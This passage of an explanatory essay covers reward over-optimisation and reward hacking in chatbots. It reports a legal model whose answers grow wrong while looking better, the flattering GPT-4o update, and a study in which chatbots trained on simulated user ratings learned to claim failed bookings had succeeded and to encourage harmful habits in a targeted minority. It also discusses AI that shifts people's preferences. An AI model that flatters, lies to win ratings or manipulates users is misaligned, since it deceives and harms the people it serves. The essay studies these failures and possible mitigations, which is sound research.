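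As they optimised harder, the true score rose and then fell. They tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one the reward model likes best. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score R followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how much early optimisation raises the true score, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the true score under best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls back to 0 when d = 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

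Normal errors alone would never make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because the chatbots began writing answers unlike those the reward models had learned from. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model.

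Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data, which the 2022 experiments hadn't established. They used a much larger model as the stand-in for people and trained reward models of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score the chatbot could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

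This growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from about 2.5 to 3.6. If the pattern continued, raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The theory behind the formula also implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of M, because optimising further risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

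The slow growth persisted when the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the verdicts. The exact formula is less certain, because for the smallest reward model log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M. Both teams used a reward model as the true standard, so neither could detect faults in human ratings, such as a preference for flattery.

Over-optimisation can make answers look better as they get worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal reasoning model through training. On 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon, so a client without legal training would probably have thought the model was improving. In a smaller test, accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while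 the reward rose.

### When approval is the target

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the chatbot's main model. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the updated model "overly flattering or agreeable" and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

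On 2 May, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reporting that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

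The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of them measured flattery. A small trial suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same signal OpenAI had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to win ratings by flattering people would do well in them.

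Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when chatbots are trained mainly to get good user ratings. They repeatedly trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the booking system failed when the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the user couldn't see this. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and the chatbot learned to give it.

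The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This behaviour earns the most reward because each group gets the answers it rates highly. It is also hard to detect, since about 98 in 100 randomly chosen conversations would look fine.

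Attempts to prevent this had mixed results:

- **Adding safety examples to the training data** did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. But it improved some scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.
- **Having another model filter out harmful conversations** often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of travelling.

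The experiment shows that a small minority of users can be enough to cause the problem, and that average ratings can hide what happens to them. It doesn't show how common such users are, because the researchers simulated users who gave the kind of feedback they were worried about. Maya might belong to that minority only after midnight, if she gives a thumbs-up to an assistant that tells her one more hour won't hurt.

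### When the AI changes what people want

The booking chatbot deceived its users but did not change what they wanted. An assistant that talks to Maya every day could also change what she wants, and a learned reward may give it an incentive to do so. For example, she would be easier to please if she came to think that sleep was overrated.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them at first, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will convert him whenever it plans more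 than two steps ahead.

Using Bob's final opinion is worse, because the AI then has a reason to convert him even if it acts only once. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF resembles this, since people judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. Using his original opinion would protect him in this case. But if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind.

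A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives, since an AI that plans for one conversation gains nothing from a change that takes ten. It doesn't remove the incentive to use clickbait, which earns reward immediately and reduces trust only later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. The most careful one accepts a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might come to have, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that standard.

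Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence people's preferences and propose rules for how it may do so. They would let an AI pursue a person's well-being only within five constraints:

- It must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and deeper values.
- The person must be able to endorse the result when looking back.
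- There are limits on how far and how fast it may shift the person's preferences.
- It must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The limit on influence caps the total difference, over time, between the person's preferences and what they would have been under some baseline. Suppose Maya's liking for late-night videos would stay at 60 out of 100 without the assistant, but rises to 62, 64 and 66 over three weeks with it. The differences of 2, 4 and 6 add up to 12, so the assistant would exceed a limit of 10.

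Those numbers are hard to get. Nobody can measure Maya's preferences directly, and the baseline depends on how her life would have gone without the AI. Kanwal and Tran also admit that this baseline is a poor standard when someone's existing habits harm them, as in addiction. Their paper is a sketch and reports no experiments. Its test of endorsement uses the person's final preferences, so a converted Bob would pass it. The limits on influence and false beliefs would have to protect him instead.

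### What might keep a learned reward safe

Stopping early has the best experimental support. In both sets of scaling experiments, moderate optimisation improved the true score. The researchers could see that score, but developers usually can't, so it is hard for them to know when to stop. A KL penalty doesn't solve this. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping sooner and did not give a better true score at the same distance from the original chatbot, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

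*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also makes a theoretical case for limiting how capable the system is. It studies a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises this reward will probably cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe, because doing that much damage takes skill. The paper also proves that limiting capability by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes, though a company with competitors may not want to accept the limit.

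Developers could also keep the reward model uncertain, just as Russell's machine is uncertain about human preferences. A common method is to train several reward models and judge each answer by the lowest score it receives. If three models score one answer 5, 5 and 5 and another 9, 9 and 0, the first answer wins because its lowest score is higher. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which methods like this reduced over-optimisation. One of them, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), found that groups of reward models didn't eliminate reward hacking. This is to be expected, because comparing the models can reveal only errors they don't share. If they were all trained on the judgments of raters who enjoy flattery, they will all give flattery high scores.

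Collecting fresh comparisons as the chatbot changes should help with unfamiliar answers, and would have helped the Pong player that learned only to keep the rally going. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final true score by β × d × log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds would therefore raise the score by the same amount. They did not test this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

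New feedback won't help if the feedback is the problem. Williams and colleagues collected new ratings in every round, but the chatbots still became more manipulative as training went on. Similarly, once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he will say in every new survey that he wants more of them.

The remaining option is to judge influence by what the person endorsed beforehand. The support for this comes from simple models like Bob's, where it stops the AI from converting him. It can still go wrong for someone whose original wish was unwise. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that went by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Asking people which kinds of change they would welcome would probably be safer than holding them to a particular goal. Maya could say in advance that she'd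 be glad to learn to enjoy reading in the evening, that she doesn't want anyone to talk her out of caring about sleep, and that she may revise both answers after a week without the assistant there to persuade her. No experiment has yet shown that people can foresee which changes they will be glad of.

### Hand-written, learned and evolved rewards compared

The three kinds of reward fail in different ways under strong optimisation, and different people are in a position to notice.

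| Reward | What can go wrong | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | The agent raises the measurement without achieving the goal, as with the shaken tracker | Anyone who checks the goal directly, unless the agent hides what it does |
| Learned | The agent finds answers the model overrates, or changes the people who rate them | Testers whose opinions played no part in the training |
| Evolved | The agent pursues the reward in situations where it no longer serves the purpose it evolved for | Whoever is still measuring that purpose |

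People can check a hand-written reward by reading it, but they have to test a reward model to find its errors. A learned reward leaves out fewer of the things people care about, but its failures are more likely to please the people who would otherwise complain. For example, the users who tried the new GPT-4o liked it.

There is less evidence on evolved rewards, but people's use of contraception shows that such a reward can diverge from what selection favoured. Nobody was watching for this during human evolution, whereas developers who ran their own evolutionary search could check the resulting behaviour against their fitness measure. However, the search would already have optimised for that measure, so a high score would prove little. If developers copied the human social drives instead, they would have to watch for the ways sympathy fails in people.

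The theorem by Marklund and colleagues covers any fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, whether it was designed, learned or evolved. It does not cover Byrnes's proposal, because the reward there depends partly on what the agent is thinking, though an agent could game that reward too.

With any of these rewards, Maya would benefit from a check that the assistant has never been rewarded for passing. A friend who sees her every week might notice that she has become tired or stopped talking about things she used to love. If the developers used the friend's opinion as a reward, the assistant would have a reason to win the friend over too.
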